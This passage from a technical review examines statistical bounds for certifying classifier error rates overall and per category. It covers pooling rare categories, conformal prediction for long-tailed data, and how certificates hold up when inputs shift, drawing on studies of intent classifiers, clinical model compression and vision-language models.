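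*Why Agent Caching Fails and How to Fix It* (Basu, 2026) uses 1,102 English examples covering eight intents from MASSIVE, Amazon's collection of assistant commands. NyayaBench v2 is Basu's own collection, drawn from voice assistants, smart-home devices and similar sources. Basu alone labelled it with 528 detailed intents and then merged these into 20, so that "find a recipe" and "get directions" both count as searching the web. The classifier was right 91 percent of the time on MASSIVE and 55 percent on NyayaBench.

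The other two data sets, CLINC-150 and Banking77, have real intents but simulated confidence scores. Basu generated the scores to match published accuracy figures, so the results are better evidence about the bounds than about any classifier.

Basu used half of each data set for calibration. The table shows the acceptance rate on the other half, with $\alpha$ and $\delta$ both at 10 percent. "None" means no threshold qualified, and a dash means Basu's tables omit the combination.

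| Bound | MASSIVE | NyayaBench v2 | CLINC-150 | Banking77 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding, δ split over 100 thresholds | 73.8% | none | 93.2% | 77.3% |
| Empirical Bernstein, δ split over 100 thresholds | 79.6% | none | – | – |
| Hoeffding, highest threshold first | 94.0% | 3.4% | 94.3% | 80.2% |
| Empirical Bernstein, highest threshold first | 94.0% | 3.4% | – | – |
| Exact binomial, highest threshold first | 100.0% | 18.5% | 95.2% | 81.8% |
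| Betting, highest threshold first | 96.0% | 18.5% | 95.5% | 81.2% |
| PAC-Bayes (using MASSIVE as a prior for NyayaBench) | 94.0% | 14.4% | 93.9% | 79.2% |
| Wasserstein, allowing for a 1-point shift | 62.7% | none | 91.3% | 73.7% |
| Conditional value at risk, worst fifth of cases | none | none | 19.1% | none |

The empirical Bernstein bound works like Hoeffding's but uses the variance observed in the data. The betting bound rules out any error rate if a gambler betting against it would have multiplied the stake by $1/\delta$. PAC-Bayes starts from a prior guess at the error rate. The last two bounds do badly partly because they guarantee more than the others. One allows for the error rate to rise after launch, and the other limits the average loss in the worst fifth of cases.

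Basu writes that the betting bound is the tightest on all four data sets, but the paper's tables do not support this. At a 10 percent limit, the exact bound accepts a larger share than the betting bound on MASSIVE and Banking77, the same share on NyayaBench and a slightly smaller one on CLINC-150. Which bound accepts more also depends on the limit. At 1 percent on MASSIVE, the exact bound accepts 48.5 percent and the betting bound 6.0 percent, while at 20 percent on NyayaBench, the betting bound accepts 41.1 percent and the exact bound 32.9 percent.

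Zhou and Wang compared the same bounds on simulated errors with a true rate of 10 percent, 200 examples and $\delta$ at 5 percent. The average upper bound was 14.3 percent for the exact method, 15.6 for betting and 18.7 for Hoeffding. When each prediction is either right or wrong, the exact bound seems the better default, and it is easier to compute. The betting bound is more useful for losses that take values between 0 and 1.

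On the two real data sets, no certified threshold exceeded its limit on the test half. This is reassuring but not strong evidence. Basu split each data set only once, so the many combinations of bound, limit and failure probability for each data set share one calibration sample.

### Is 120 examples per intent the right rule?

Basu then calibrated each intent separately, again with $\alpha$ and $\delta$ at 10 percent. On MASSIVE, one of the eight intents passed: checking the calendar, which had 167 calibration examples. With the empirical Bernstein bound, the classifier could accept 60.7 percent of the calendar queries in the test half, and its error rate was 0.6 percent. The seven intents that failed had between 32 and 78 examples each. On NyayaBench, none of the 20 intents passed, and the largest had 16 examples.

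Basu concluded from this that a guarantee for each intent takes roughly 120 calibration examples, which is part of the case for certifying only the overall rate. But that figure is rounded up from 116, which Hoeffding's formula gives for one choice of $\alpha$ and $\delta$. A different inequality or choice would change it. At a 2 percent limit and $\delta$ of 5 percent, 120 examples are too few even for the exact bound, and Hoeffding's bound would need 3,745.

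At Basu's settings, the exact bound needs only 22 examples. All eight MASSIVE intents have at least 32, so each intent, taken on its own, has some threshold that passes. This follows from the counts alone. Basu used the exact bound for the overall comparison but the Hoeffding and Bernstein bounds for the per-intent results.

An intent that passes may still have a low acceptance rate. With 32 examples the exact bound allows no errors, and with 78 it allows four. If the classifier is right about 91 percent of the time on a small intent, it will get about three of 32 examples wrong, and the threshold has to rise until the classifier defers all three. If one of them has a high confidence score, the classifier may accept almost nothing. Basu does not report the scores for these seven intents, so it is unclear how many would keep a useful acceptance rate.

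A joint claim over all eight intents, with a separate threshold for each, takes 42 examples per intent, so the smallest intent would have too few. With one shared threshold, 22 are still enough. A shared threshold may also be the only kind an assistant could use, because separate thresholds work only if the intents in this test are the ones the classifier assigned, and Basu doesn't say whether they are.

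No intent in NyayaBench can meet the 10 percent limit under any of these bounds. The largest intent has 16 examples, and even with no errors its exact upper bound is 13.4 percent; the smaller intents have higher bounds. Part of the shortage comes from the experiment, since Basu's earlier paper used 1,193 English test examples from NyayaBench and this one used 280. Half of the larger set would have given about 30 calibration examples per intent on average, enough for some intents to pass. But the classifier is wrong nearly half the time, so they would probably have passed only at thresholds that accept very few inputs.

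### Two routes to a rare category

The smallest category in the ten-category filter has 1 percent of the traffic, so even 149 examples of it may be hard to find. The organisation could instead protect that category by certifying an overall error rate of at most 0.02 percent. By the exact formula, this takes 14,978 randomly chosen messages with no errors among them.

As with the on-average rule, the direct route needs about as many labels as the other route, because both sample sizes are close to $\ln(1/\delta)/(\alpha p_k)$ when $\alpha$ is small. If only one message in a hundred belongs to the category, finding 149 messages from it takes about 14,900 random messages, and the organisation has to label all of these to discover which ones belong. To be 95 percent sure of finding 149, it needs about 17,000.

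The direct route still lets the filter accept more messages, but it saves labels only if the organisation can seek out examples of the category. This is easy when the category is visible before labelling, as with the role of a field or the language of a message, because the organisation can then pick out 149 inputs and label only those. Covering all ten categories takes 1,490 labels with separate claims or a shared threshold, and 2,630 for a joint claim with ten thresholds. Random sampling would take about ten times as many, because the whole sample must be large enough to include enough examples of the rarest category.

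When the category is a true label such as fraud, deliberately collecting examples is riskier. Old case files contain only the fraud that somebody noticed, and a keyword search finds only the messages that use the expected words. Both are likely to be easier for the filter than the fraud it will receive after launch. The bound assumes that the 149 examples are a random sample of the category's future inputs, and collecting more easy examples doesn't make the sample any more representative. An organisation that has to relabel after its inputs change also has to pay for the examples again.

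### When separate bounds cost little

With enough examples in each category, separate bounds can have little drawback. The best evidence comes from an October 2026 clinical study, *Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?*, in which Lazem and Teahan (2026) examined when a compressed language model can replace the full version. Compression stores the model's weights with fewer bits, which saves memory but can change some answers. Each model had to accept or reject facts that another model had supposedly extracted from patient records. An error here is any disagreement with the full model, whether or not the full model is right. If the compressed model's confidence is too low, the decision goes to the full model.

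Lazem and Teahan tested 11 models on 2,500 decisions from 2,484 patients, using half for calibration. They set the disagreement limit at 5 percent of accepted decisions and $\delta$ at 10 percent. With one threshold for both decision classes, the overall disagreement rate stayed within the limit on the test half, but the rate exceeded it in six of the 22 combinations of model and decision class. The highest rate was for OpenBioLLM-70B, whose compressed version disagreed with the full one on 17.4 percent of its "reject" decisions.

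They then calibrated "accept" and "reject" separately, which is possible at run time because the classes are the compressed model's own answers. Separate bounds changed the cost by between −0.8 and +7.9 percent of the cost of always using the full model, with a median of +2.3 percent. The median model passed about 3 percent more of its decisions to the full version, and the worst about 10 percent more. Only Mistral-7B had a lower cost, presumably because its easier class no longer had to share a threshold with the harder one.

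Most of the models had several hundred calibration examples in each class, but some fell below the sample-size floor. Lazem and Teahan split $\delta$ over both classes and 50 candidate thresholds, so a class needed at least 135 accepted examples, even with no errors. BioMistral-7B gave only four "reject" answers in the calibration set and OpenBioLLM-70B gave 91, so both had to pass every "reject" decision to the full model. MMed-Llama-3.1-70B gave 145, which was just enough, but it failed because too many of them were disagreements.

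The proof doesn't cover the version of the method that produced these penalties, because it uses the same data to choose the candidate thresholds and to compute the bounds. A stricter version uses separate data for each step, includes one decision per patient and corrects for the choice of compression method. It raised the penalty by a further 1.0 point at the median and 8.2 points at most, and a fourth model lost its whole "reject" class.

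The study's conditions favour separate bounds because it has two classes, Lazem and Teahan constructed the data to balance acceptable and unacceptable facts, and a compressed model usually agrees with the original. Salem and colleagues worked with actual mistakes on multiple-choice questions, grouped partly by difficulty. For their two main models, setting a limit for every group instead of one overall limit reduced the acceptance rate by 22 to 37 percentage points. Splitting $\delta$ over the five groups in their hierarchy made almost no difference. The loss came mainly from holding the harder questions to the same limit as the easy ones.

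## Grouping categories that are too rare to certify

A category with 1 percent of the traffic may not reach 149 labelled examples before launch. The organisation can merge it with other categories and certify the group, use other data to help set its threshold, or stop the classifier from acting alone on it. These methods often improve the classifier's behaviour on rare categories, but few of them prove anything about a single rare category.

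### Pooling

To pool categories, the organisation merges their calibration examples and computes one error rate and one bound for the merged set. If the pool $G$ has share $p_G$, its error rate is the average of its members' rates, weighted by share. The argument for the overall bound then applies inside the pool:

$$r_G = \sum_{k \in G} \frac{p_k}{p_G}\, r_k \le \alpha \quad\Longrightarrow\quad r_k \le \alpha\,\frac{p_G}{p_k}.$$

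Rahman and colleagues needed a pool for credentials, the fields of a tool call that determine whose authority the agent acts under. For each role, their procedure computes $1/(n_k+1)$, the lowest limit that the on-average rule can meet with $n_k$ examples. If this is higher than the limit wanted for the role, the role joins a pool of high-risk roles and uses the pool's threshold.

Between 0 and 22 credential fields were available for calibration, depending on the model and the split. A 1 percent limit requires 99 fields under the on-average rule and about 300 for a high-probability certificate with $\delta$ at 5 percent. All six models together produced only about 91 fields, which could support a limit of about 3 percent. That limit would apply to the average over the six models, but a deployment would normally use only one.

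Pooling credentials with targets and commands gave about 200 to 700 fields per model, enough for a 1 percent limit under the on-average rule. Qwen2.5-7B had the smallest pool, which would still be too small for a high-probability certificate at 1 percent. The tests found no violations in credential fields.

The certificate limits the average error rate over the pool, and credentials are a tiny part of the pool. With GPT-4o, 8 to 22 of roughly 500 pooled fields were credentials, so a 1 percent limit on the pool allows an error rate of 23 to 62 percent among credentials. Rahman and colleagues therefore call the role "empirically controlled rather than individually certified".

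In the ten-category filter, the overall certificate guaranteed nothing about the three smallest categories, which have 2, 2 and 1 percent of the traffic. Pooled, they have 5 percent, so about 2,980 random messages should contain 149 from the pool. Getting 149 from the smallest category alone would take about 14,900 messages. A 2 percent limit on the pool's error rate guarantees error rates of at most 5, 5 and 10 percent in the three categories.

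Pooling helps less than it seems to. The same 2,980 messages include about 30 from the smallest category, and if the filter makes no errors on those, the exact bound gives a 10 percent limit without pooling. Pooling does add a limit on the combined error rate of the three categories, so their error rates cannot all be at their individual limits at once.

The filter does not have access to a message's true category, so it cannot apply a separate threshold to the pool. The shared threshold has to meet the error bound for the pool as well as for each of the seven larger categories. The smallest of these eight groups makes up 4 percent of the traffic, so about 3,700 random messages are enough on average.

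The organisation can also weight the pool's members equally, using the method of Bhattacharyya and colleagues. A 2 percent limit then guarantees at most 6 percent in each of the three categories, on average over calibration samples. Because the method corrects for sampling error, it needs at least 17 messages from the smallest category. If that category has fewer, the organisation may lower its weight, because the proof allows weights to depend on the number of examples in each category, though not on their scores.

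### Clustering by score distribution

Clustered conformal prediction, introduced in *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes*, chooses the groups from data. It produces prediction sets, using a score that is higher when a label fits the input less well:

1. Split the calibration set at random into two parts.
2. In the first part, summarise each category by a few quantiles of its scores, such as the median and the 90th percentile.
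3. Group categories with similar summaries, using the standard k-means algorithm. Any category with too few examples for a summary (fewer than nine, for a 90 percent target) goes into a "null" cluster.
4. In the second part, compute one threshold for each cluster from all its examples. The null cluster gets the overall threshold.

The proof guarantees only average coverage within each cluster. Coverage for a single category also depends on how similar the members' scores are. If the cumulative score distributions of any two members differ by at most $\epsilon$ everywhere, each member has coverage of at least $1-\alpha-\epsilon$. But $\epsilon$ is unknown, and estimating it for a rare category requires more examples than are available. The rarest categories go into the null cluster, which has no guarantee of its own.

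Clustering works well for categories that are only moderately rare. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the paper's experiments used an average of 20 calibration examples per class and a 90 percent target. Coverage in a class differed from the target by an average of 5.2 percentage points with one overall threshold, 5.4 with a threshold for each class and 3.9 with clusters. The prediction sets averaged 1.9, 23.0 and 2.7 labels, respectively. The paper recommends clustering when classes have around 20 to 75 examples on average, and a single overall threshold when most have fewer than 10.

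### Compromise thresholds for long-tailed data

*Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (Ding, Fermanian and Salmon, 2025) studies data in which a few classes are common and many are rare. It uses Pl@ntNet-300K, which has photographs of 1,081 plant species, and iNaturalist-2018, which covers 8,142 species of plants and animals. Training used most images of the rare species, so 105 species in Pl@ntNet-300K and 606 in iNaturalist-2018 had no calibration examples.

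One of their methods, the prevalence-adjusted score, divides the classifier's predicted probability for a label by that label's share of the training data:

$$\frac{\hat p(y \mid x)}{\hat p(y)} .$$

The prediction set contains every label whose ratio of predicted probability to share passes one overall threshold. A species with a predicted probability of 2 percent and a share of 0.01 percent has a ratio of 200, while one with a predicted probability of 40 percent and a share of 5 percent has a ratio of 8. If the probabilities were exactly right, no other method with the same average set size could achieve higher coverage averaged equally over species. The proven guarantee applies only to overall coverage.

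Their other method interpolates between the overall threshold $\hat q$ and the species' own threshold $\hat q_y$:

$$\tau\, \hat q_y + (1-\tau)\, \hat q .$$

For a species with too few examples, $\hat q_y$ is set to the highest possible score. Interpolation guarantees even less, only that overall coverage is at least $1-2\alpha$, or 80 percent when the target is 90. The bound holds because the interpolated threshold is never below the lower of $\hat q_y$ and $\hat q$, and each of those excludes the true label with probability at most $\alpha$. In the experiments, overall coverage stayed above 90 percent.

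| Method, with a 90% target | Proven coverage | Pl@ntNet: labels per set | Pl@ntNet: species with coverage of 50% or less | iNaturalist: labels per set | iNaturalist: species with coverage of 50% or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One overall threshold | 90% overall | 1.57 | 38.9% | 10.9 | 5.8% |
| A threshold for each species | 90% in each species | 780 | 0% | 7,430 | 0% |
| Clusters | 90% in each cluster except the null one | 1.57 | 39.8% | 8.4 | 5.9% |
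| Prevalence-adjusted score | 90% overall | 2.57 | 16.7% | 11.3 | 4.2% |
| Interpolated, τ = 0.9 | 80% overall | 2.24 | 24.8% | 16.8 | 3.4% |
| Interpolated, τ = 0.999 | 80% overall | 7.58 | 9.8% | 55.8 | 1.0% |

On Pl@ntNet, the prevalence-adjusted score more than halved the number of badly covered species but added one label per set. Clustering didn't help, because it uses the overall threshold for species that are too rare to cluster. Clustering also missed the overall target on both collections, with coverage of about 88 percent. The common species probably lost the surplus coverage they have under a single threshold, while the rare ones in the null cluster stayed well below 90 percent.

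The figures for badly covered species are rough. In Pl@ntNet, 69 percent of species have fewer than ten test images, and in iNaturalist 90 percent do. If a species has only one test image, its measured coverage can only be 0 or 100 percent.

Liu, Huang and Ong (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Meets Long-tail Classification*, instead penalise common labels that the classifier ranks low. On a long-tailed version of ImageNet, this cut their measure of the coverage gap between common and rare classes from 2.18 to 1.11 and made the prediction sets slightly smaller. Again, the method guarantees only overall coverage. Their simpler baseline, which calibrates the common and rare classes as two pools, does guarantee coverage for each pool.

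Bhattacharyya and colleagues' method can guarantee average coverage that gives rare species more weight. On a reduced version of Pl@ntNet with 330 species, they counted each of the 33 rarest ten times as heavily as the others. This weighted coverage was 65.6 percent with one overall threshold and the ordinary score, and their method raised it to the 90 percent target.

Larger sets would make the message filter defer more messages, because it can act only when one label remains, whereas a plant app can show its user eight candidates.

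### Borrowing evidence

In *Predicted Class Correction*, Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026) predict thresholds for categories with no calibration examples. The last layer of a typical image classifier has one row of weights for each label, and labels with similar rows are easy to confuse. For each category that has examples, the method measures the difference between the category's own threshold and the overall one. It fits a regression to predict this difference, mainly from the geometry of the rows, and corrects every category's threshold by a fraction of the predicted difference. In the ImageNet tests, the best fraction was about a tenth, and the full correction made coverage much worse for the worst-covered class. The method then shifts all the thresholds by the same amount to restore overall coverage.

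To test this, Octadion and colleagues deleted the calibration examples of 300 ImageNet classes. Coverage in the worst of these classes rose by 5.8 percentage points (95 percent interval 0.6 to 11.0) with no change in average set size. Grouping classes by the same features, with one threshold per group, gained 5.4 points (−0.4 to 11.2), so the regression may add little. The 300 classes also had plenty of training images. When Octadion and colleagues altered the rows to resemble those of truly rare classes, the gain became a loss of 1.4 points.

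The guarantee covers only the average over categories that supplied calibration data. Octadion and colleagues point out that no procedure can extend it to a category without such data. Improvements are also difficult to measure. With fewer than about 35 test examples per class, they could not show any gain in the worst class, even for a method that had seen the test labels.

Basu's "transfer-informed betting" instead uses the error rate in a domain with plenty of data as a starting guess for the rate in a domain with little. In the betting bound, the gambler can use this guess to decide how much to stake on each new example. The bound remains valid even if the guess is wrong, provided the gambler fixes each stake before seeing the example.

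Borrowing of this kind can tighten a bound, but it cannot reduce the minimum number of examples. If a category's true error rate is just above 2 percent, 148 examples in a row will still be free of errors slightly more than 5 percent of the time. Any rule that certifies a 2 percent limit from fewer than 149 error-free examples therefore has a failure probability above 5 percent, whatever other data it uses, unless it assumes that the two categories are alike. For instance, an organisation could assume that the rare category's error rate is at most one percentage point above that of a related category. It could then certify the related category at 1 percent and claim 2 percent for the rare one, but that claim could be wrong if the assumption is.

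### Refusing to act

If the classifier never acts alone on a category, its error rate there is zero by definition, and no calibration examples are needed. Rahman and colleagues offer blocking as the alternative to pooling when a role has too few examples. The agent can then restore a trusted value, abandon the call or ask a person. Never letting the classifier act alone seems the best fallback for a rare category that the operator can recognise in advance and where errors do serious harm. It is the only option here that meets a strict limit for the category itself, and it adds little human work because the category is rare. If the filter's three smallest categories could be recognised on arrival, deferring all of them would add at most 5 percent of the traffic to the human workload.

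It works much less well when the category is a true label such as fraud, because fraud that the filter mistakes for an invoice still gets through. The filter could defer every message that it considers even slightly likely to be fraud. That might catch most of the remaining fraud, but the fraction it misses is another error rate, and bounding that rate requires labelled examples of fraud.

### Choosing the groups

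A limit on a pool's errors allows them to fall in any of its categories, so an error should do roughly the same harm in each. This would rule out pooling fraud with newsletters. Rahman and colleagues' pool meets the condition because outside text should never determine a target, a credential or a command.

The members' scores should also have similar distributions, so that the pool's error rate is close to each member's own. *A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification* (2024) concluded that grouping classes by their score distributions was optimal for conformal prediction, while grouping them by a known hierarchy was more informative about the underlying process. For very rare categories, however, the estimated score distributions are mostly noise. In a related method that uses data from similar classes, Ding and colleagues got better results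 by matching species on how common they were than by matching them on estimated score quantiles. Grouping by a hierarchy needs no such estimates. On the reduced Pl@ntNet, Bhattacharyya and colleagues cut the average prediction set from 58.1 labels to 10.7 by calibrating by genus instead of by species.

Categories grouped together should also be similar in size. If the filter's smallest category is pooled with its largest, it makes up 1/41 of the pool, so a 2 percent limit on the pool's error rate allows the smallest category an error rate as high as 82 percent.

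The organisation must fix the groups before it sees the errors in the certification data. Suppose the filter gets 3 of 10 messages wrong in the smallest category and none of 400 in the largest. Merging the two gives 3 errors in 410, which passes the exact test for a 2 percent limit with $\delta$ at 5 percent. Someone who had seen the three errors could choose this grouping to hide them, and the 5 percent guarantee on the failure probability would no longer hold.

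Categories can safely be grouped by how many examples each has, since these counts contain no information about errors. Grouping them by scores requires separate data. The rule of thumb in *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* sets aside 57 percent of the calibration set for clustering when 100 categories have enough examples to cluster. An organisation with only ten categories can probably choose its groups using severity and pilot data, and keep the whole calibration set for the bound.

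## How each kind of bound fares when the inputs change

A certificate applies to inputs like those in the calibration set, but inputs change after launch. In a change of mix, only the shares of the categories change. For example, invoices make up more of the mail in January but look the same as before. Per-category bounds remain valid after such a change, but overall bounds do not. Both can fail when the inputs within a category change, such as when fraudsters adopt a new style.

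### A change of mix

Suppose the filter errs on 1 percent of the messages in each of nine categories and on 50 percent in the rarest, which has 1 percent of the traffic. The overall error rate is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 50, or about 1.5 percent, which is within the 2 percent limit. If the rarest category grows to 10 percent of the traffic, the overall rate becomes 0.90 × 1 + 0.10 × 50, or 5.9 percent, although the filter's error rate in each category has not changed.

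In general, let the shares change from $p_k$ to $p'_k$ while the inputs within each category stay the same. Each $r_k$ depends only on the threshold and the inputs within category $k$, so it stays the same too. The new overall rate $R'$ averages the same ten numbers with different weights, and an average cannot exceed its largest member:

$$R' = \sum_k p'_k\, r_k \le \max_k r_k .$$

A joint certificate that every category's error rate is at most 2 percent therefore also bounds the overall rate at 2 percent under any mix, even one the organisation doesn't know. But this overall bound is only as tight as the loosest category bound. In the example, the largest $r_k$ is 50 percent, so the overall bound is also 50 percent.

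An overall certificate weakens as categories grow:

$$R' = \sum_k \frac{p'_k}{p_k}\, p_k r_k \le \left(\max_k \frac{p'_k}{p_k}\right) R .$$

If no category more than doubles its share, a 2 percent limit rises to at most 4 percent. If the rarest category grows tenfold, the formula gives a limit of 20 percent. The true worst case is 10.9 percent, because the rarest category can account for at most one of the original two percentage points, even if the classifier gets every input in it wrong. If a category was absent from the calibration data, $p_k$ is zero and the formula gives no limit.

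The same formula applies inside a pool. If the filter's three smallest categories share a 2 percent error limit and the smallest grows tenfold while the others shrink in proportion, the smallest category goes from 20 to 73 percent of the pool. The pool's error rate can then reach 7.3 percent.

*Powerful batch conformal prediction for classification* (2024) gives a small demonstration with prediction sets. The calibration images were 10 percent birds, 30 percent cats and 60 percent dogs, while each test batch had two birds, three cats and no dogs. Overall calibration could miss its coverage target by a wide margin, but calibration by class met it.

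This protection covers only error rates among inputs that truly belong to a category, because error rates among inputs *assigned* to a category depend on the mix of categories. In the first section's table, the filter assigned 45 messages to category A, five of them wrongly, an error rate of 11 percent. If A shrinks from 5 to 1 percent of the traffic, the filter correctly assigns about 8 messages in every 1,000 to A but still wrongly assigns about 5, so the error rate rises to 39 percent. Many organisations set their thresholds by assigned label, so a per-category bound doesn't give them this protection.

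### Reweighting the old data

An organisation that knows the new shares can correct an overall certificate by weighting each calibration example from category $k$ by $p'_k/p_k$. *PAC Prediction Sets Under Label Shift* (2023) gives this as the correct weight for this kind of shift. In simulations with about 350 calibration examples, *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) found that per-class calibration produced larger prediction sets than overall calibration when the shares stayed the same. The two methods produced sets of about the same size when the shares changed and overall calibration used the correct weights.

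The shortage of rare examples still limits reweighting. If 1,000 calibration messages include ten from the rarest category, and that category's share grows tenfold, each of the ten counts as ten messages. One extra error among them then adds a percentage point to the estimated overall rate.

In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the damage from a shift in inputs, and its repair, using five trained intent classifiers on CLINC-150. The shift came from requests that fit none of the supported intents. Such unsupported requests make up 18 percent of the benchmark's official test set but 6 percent of the data from which they drew their calibration samples. The certificate allowed an error rate of up to 10 percent among accepted requests, but when unsupported requests rose to 30 percent of the traffic, the error rate under the old thresholds was 24.7 percent.

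When reweighted with the exact new shares, the classifiers accepted 45.5 percent of requests, and their error rate on those fell to 6.5 percent. With estimated weights, they accepted 68.7 percent but got 13.3 percent of those wrong, so an error in the estimated mix was enough to exceed the error limit.

### Groups missing from the calibration set

Zhou and Wang tested bounds on groups of inputs that were absent from calibration. They simulated six groups that differed in difficulty, calibrated on three and tested on the other three. As a control, they mixed all six at random across both sets. The allowed failure probability was 10 percent. With random mixing, the exact bound failed in at most 1 percent of trials. With new groups, it failed in 11, 27 and 30 percent of trials for limits of 5, 10 and 20 percent, respectively. Since the data and the bound were the same in both cases, the additional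 failures must come from the change of groups.

They repeated the test on real detectors. One was designed to recognise AI-generated images, with four image generators in the calibration set and three new ones in the test set. At a 20 percent limit, the exact bound failed in 6 percent of trials, up from none with random mixing but still within the 10 percent allowed. The failure rate depended heavily on which generators were in the test set. In 100 further trials, the bound never failed when the test set contained at most one of the three hardest generators, failed 21 percent of the time with two of them, and failed every time with all three.

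The other detector used sound to detect faulty machines. At a 40 percent limit, the bound failed in 63 percent of the trials in which valves, the hardest machine type, were new, and in none of the other trials. The failure probability is therefore of little use for predicting whether the bound will hold in a deployment with new groups, because that depends mostly on which groups arrive.

With a 10 percent limit, using the strictest of the calibration groups' thresholds reduced failures in the simulation from 27 to 1 percent, but it also drastically reduced acceptance, as described earlier. It offers no guarantee for a new group either, since that group may be harder than all the old ones.

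### Changes within a category

A new kind of message can also appear inside an existing category. If fraud used to consist of fake prizes and now includes fake invoices, the share of fraud may stay the same while the filter's error rate on it rises. The certificate for fraud no longer applies, because it covered only the old messages.

If only category $k$ changes, the certificates for the other nine categories remain true. The overall error rate rises by at most $p_k$, even if the filter now gets every message in category $k$ wrong. For the smallest category, that limit is only one percentage point.

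One can write down a bound that survives any change by adding the distance between the old and new distributions. The usual choice is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event:

$$d(P, P') = \sup_A \big| P(A) - P'(A) \big| .$$

"The filter accepts this message and gets it wrong" is one such event, so its probability cannot change by more than the distance:

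$$R' \le R + d(P,P'), \qquad r'_k \le r_k + d(P_k, P'_k),$$

where $P_k$ and $P'_k$ are the old and new distributions within category $k$. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) gives the equivalent bound for prediction sets, but calls estimating the distance impractical without the two probability densities. The events also involve the true labels, so the organisation would need labelled new data, from which it could estimate the error rate directly.

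A worse problem is that the distance counts every difference between old and new inputs, including those that don't affect the classifier. If the old inputs are photographs and the new ones are sketches, the probability that an input is a photograph falls from 1 to 0. The distance is then 1, and the bound allows a 100 percent error rate even if the classifier classifies every sketch correctly.

Researchers have tried narrower distances, which count only differences that classifiers of a given type can detect. *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (2023) reports that the resulting bounds are also usually vacuous and often too hard to compute. In *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, Breitholtz (2023) tested existing bounds on image classification tasks and found them all vacuous.

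Basu uses a distance between the errors instead of the inputs. Because each loss is 0 or 1, this distance equals the change in the error rate. The bound therefore guarantees that a limit with one percentage point to spare will hold if the error rate rises by at most one point, but the organisation has to guess how large an allowance it needs. Basu suggests one point for seasonal changes and five for a new intent, without data to support either figure. The allowance also requires many more examples when the limit is strict. To keep a 2 percent limit after a one-point rise, the organisation must certify the filter at 1 percent at launch, which takes 299 error-free examples in a category instead of 149.

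Distance bounds are more plausible when physics limits the change, as with camera noise. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) assumes that the class shares stay fixed, that no input moves further than a known distance, and that the classifier's scores change at a limited rate as an input moves. Coverage can then fall by at most an amount proportional to the distance. In the paper's tests on altered handwritten digits, thresholds set from the original images to give 80 percent coverage gave 72 percent under the mildest change in the paper's table and 24 percent under the strongest.

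### From photographs to sketches

*Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?* (Sharma and Dutta, August 2026) examines prediction sets from the CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP families of vision-language models. These models compare an image with a written description of each label, so they can classify images without training on those particular labels. Sharma and Dutta set thresholds on ImageNet photographs with a 90 percent coverage target, then tested them on 50 sketches of each of the same 1,000 classes.

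Overall coverage fell only to about 86 percent in each family. But the worst class had no coverage, and 41 to 44 percent of classes were below the target.

Some of this would happen by chance. Even if every class had a true coverage of exactly 90 percent, the worst of 1,000 classes with 50 sketches each would typically show about 74 percent. To allow for this, Sharma and Dutta simulated the ideal case 10,000 times:

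1. For each class, draw the number of covered sketches from a binomial distribution with a 90 percent success rate and that class's real number of sketches.
2. Record the lowest coverage of any class.
3. Take as the floor the value that only 2.5 percent of these minima fall below.

In the ideal case, it would be unusual for even one class to fall below the floor of about 70 percent. In the real data, 100 to 120 classes (10 to 12 percent) did, which is too many to be noise. The shift didn't necessarily cause all of these failures, because a single overall threshold gives hard classes low coverage even without a shift. On ordinary photographs, the worst class had only about 20 percent coverage. With CLIP on a set of unshifted car photographs, overall coverage was 90 percent, but the worst class had 18 percent.

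A separate threshold for each class raised the worst class's coverage on photographs from about 20 percent to between 52 and 55 percent, but left it at zero on sketches. For CLIP, it also increased the average prediction set from 27 labels to 45. The thresholds that the classes needed on sketches were almost unrelated to those from photographs, with rank correlations between 0.09 and 0.20. Sharma and Dutta also found that accuracy, confidence and coverage on photographs were not useful predictors of which classes would fail on sketches.

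Stricter targets and larger models did not solve the problem either. With a 99.9 percent target, CLIP's sets averaged 453 of the 1,000 labels, yet coverage for the worst class was only 31 percent. Larger versions of the models were more accurate on sketches, but 10 to 13 percent of classes remained below the floor.

### When old per-class thresholds still help

A change from photographs to sketches is a severe shift. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested six shifts in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, again with a target of 90 percent, and got mixed results. "Weakest tenth" is the average coverage of the 10 percent of classes with the lowest coverage.

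| Shift | Classes | Overall coverage, one threshold | Weakest tenth, one threshold | Weakest tenth, per-class thresholds | Labels per set, one threshold | Labels per set, per-class thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human actions, new people | 60 | 88.1% | 73.5% | 81.0% | 3.9 | 4.7 |
| Human actions, new camera angle | 60 | 92.4% | 82.6% | 89.7% | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| Human actions, different sensor | 5 | 50.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.7 | 0.8 |
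| Small photographs, added noise | 100 | 83.8% | 56.4% | 70.6% | 2.6 | 3.6 |
| Office objects, clip art to photographs | 65 | 98.1% | 81.5% | 89.3% | 1.6 | 3.3 |
| Everyday objects, sketches to photographs | 345 | 97.2% | 86.9% | 78.0% | 4.9 | 13.9 |

Per-class thresholds from the old data helped the weakest classes in four of the six cases but made the sets somewhat larger. They had no effect when the sensor changed. When the inputs changed from sketches to photographs, they raised the worst class from 46 to 62 percent, but lowered the average for the weakest tenth of classes and nearly tripled the size of the sets. Han and colleagues conclude that an operator cannot predict from the old thresholds alone which of these outcomes will occur.

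Per-category calibration is often a better choice than overall calibration under a moderate shift, but its proof no longer applies, and it may perform no better or even worse.

### Why unlabelled data cannot settle it

Unlabelled new inputs cost little, but an organisation cannot dependably correct its thresholds from them under an unrestricted shift, in which both the inputs and their relation to the labels may change in any way. Han and colleagues proved that no method can do so, even with unlimited labelled old data and unlimited unlabelled new data.

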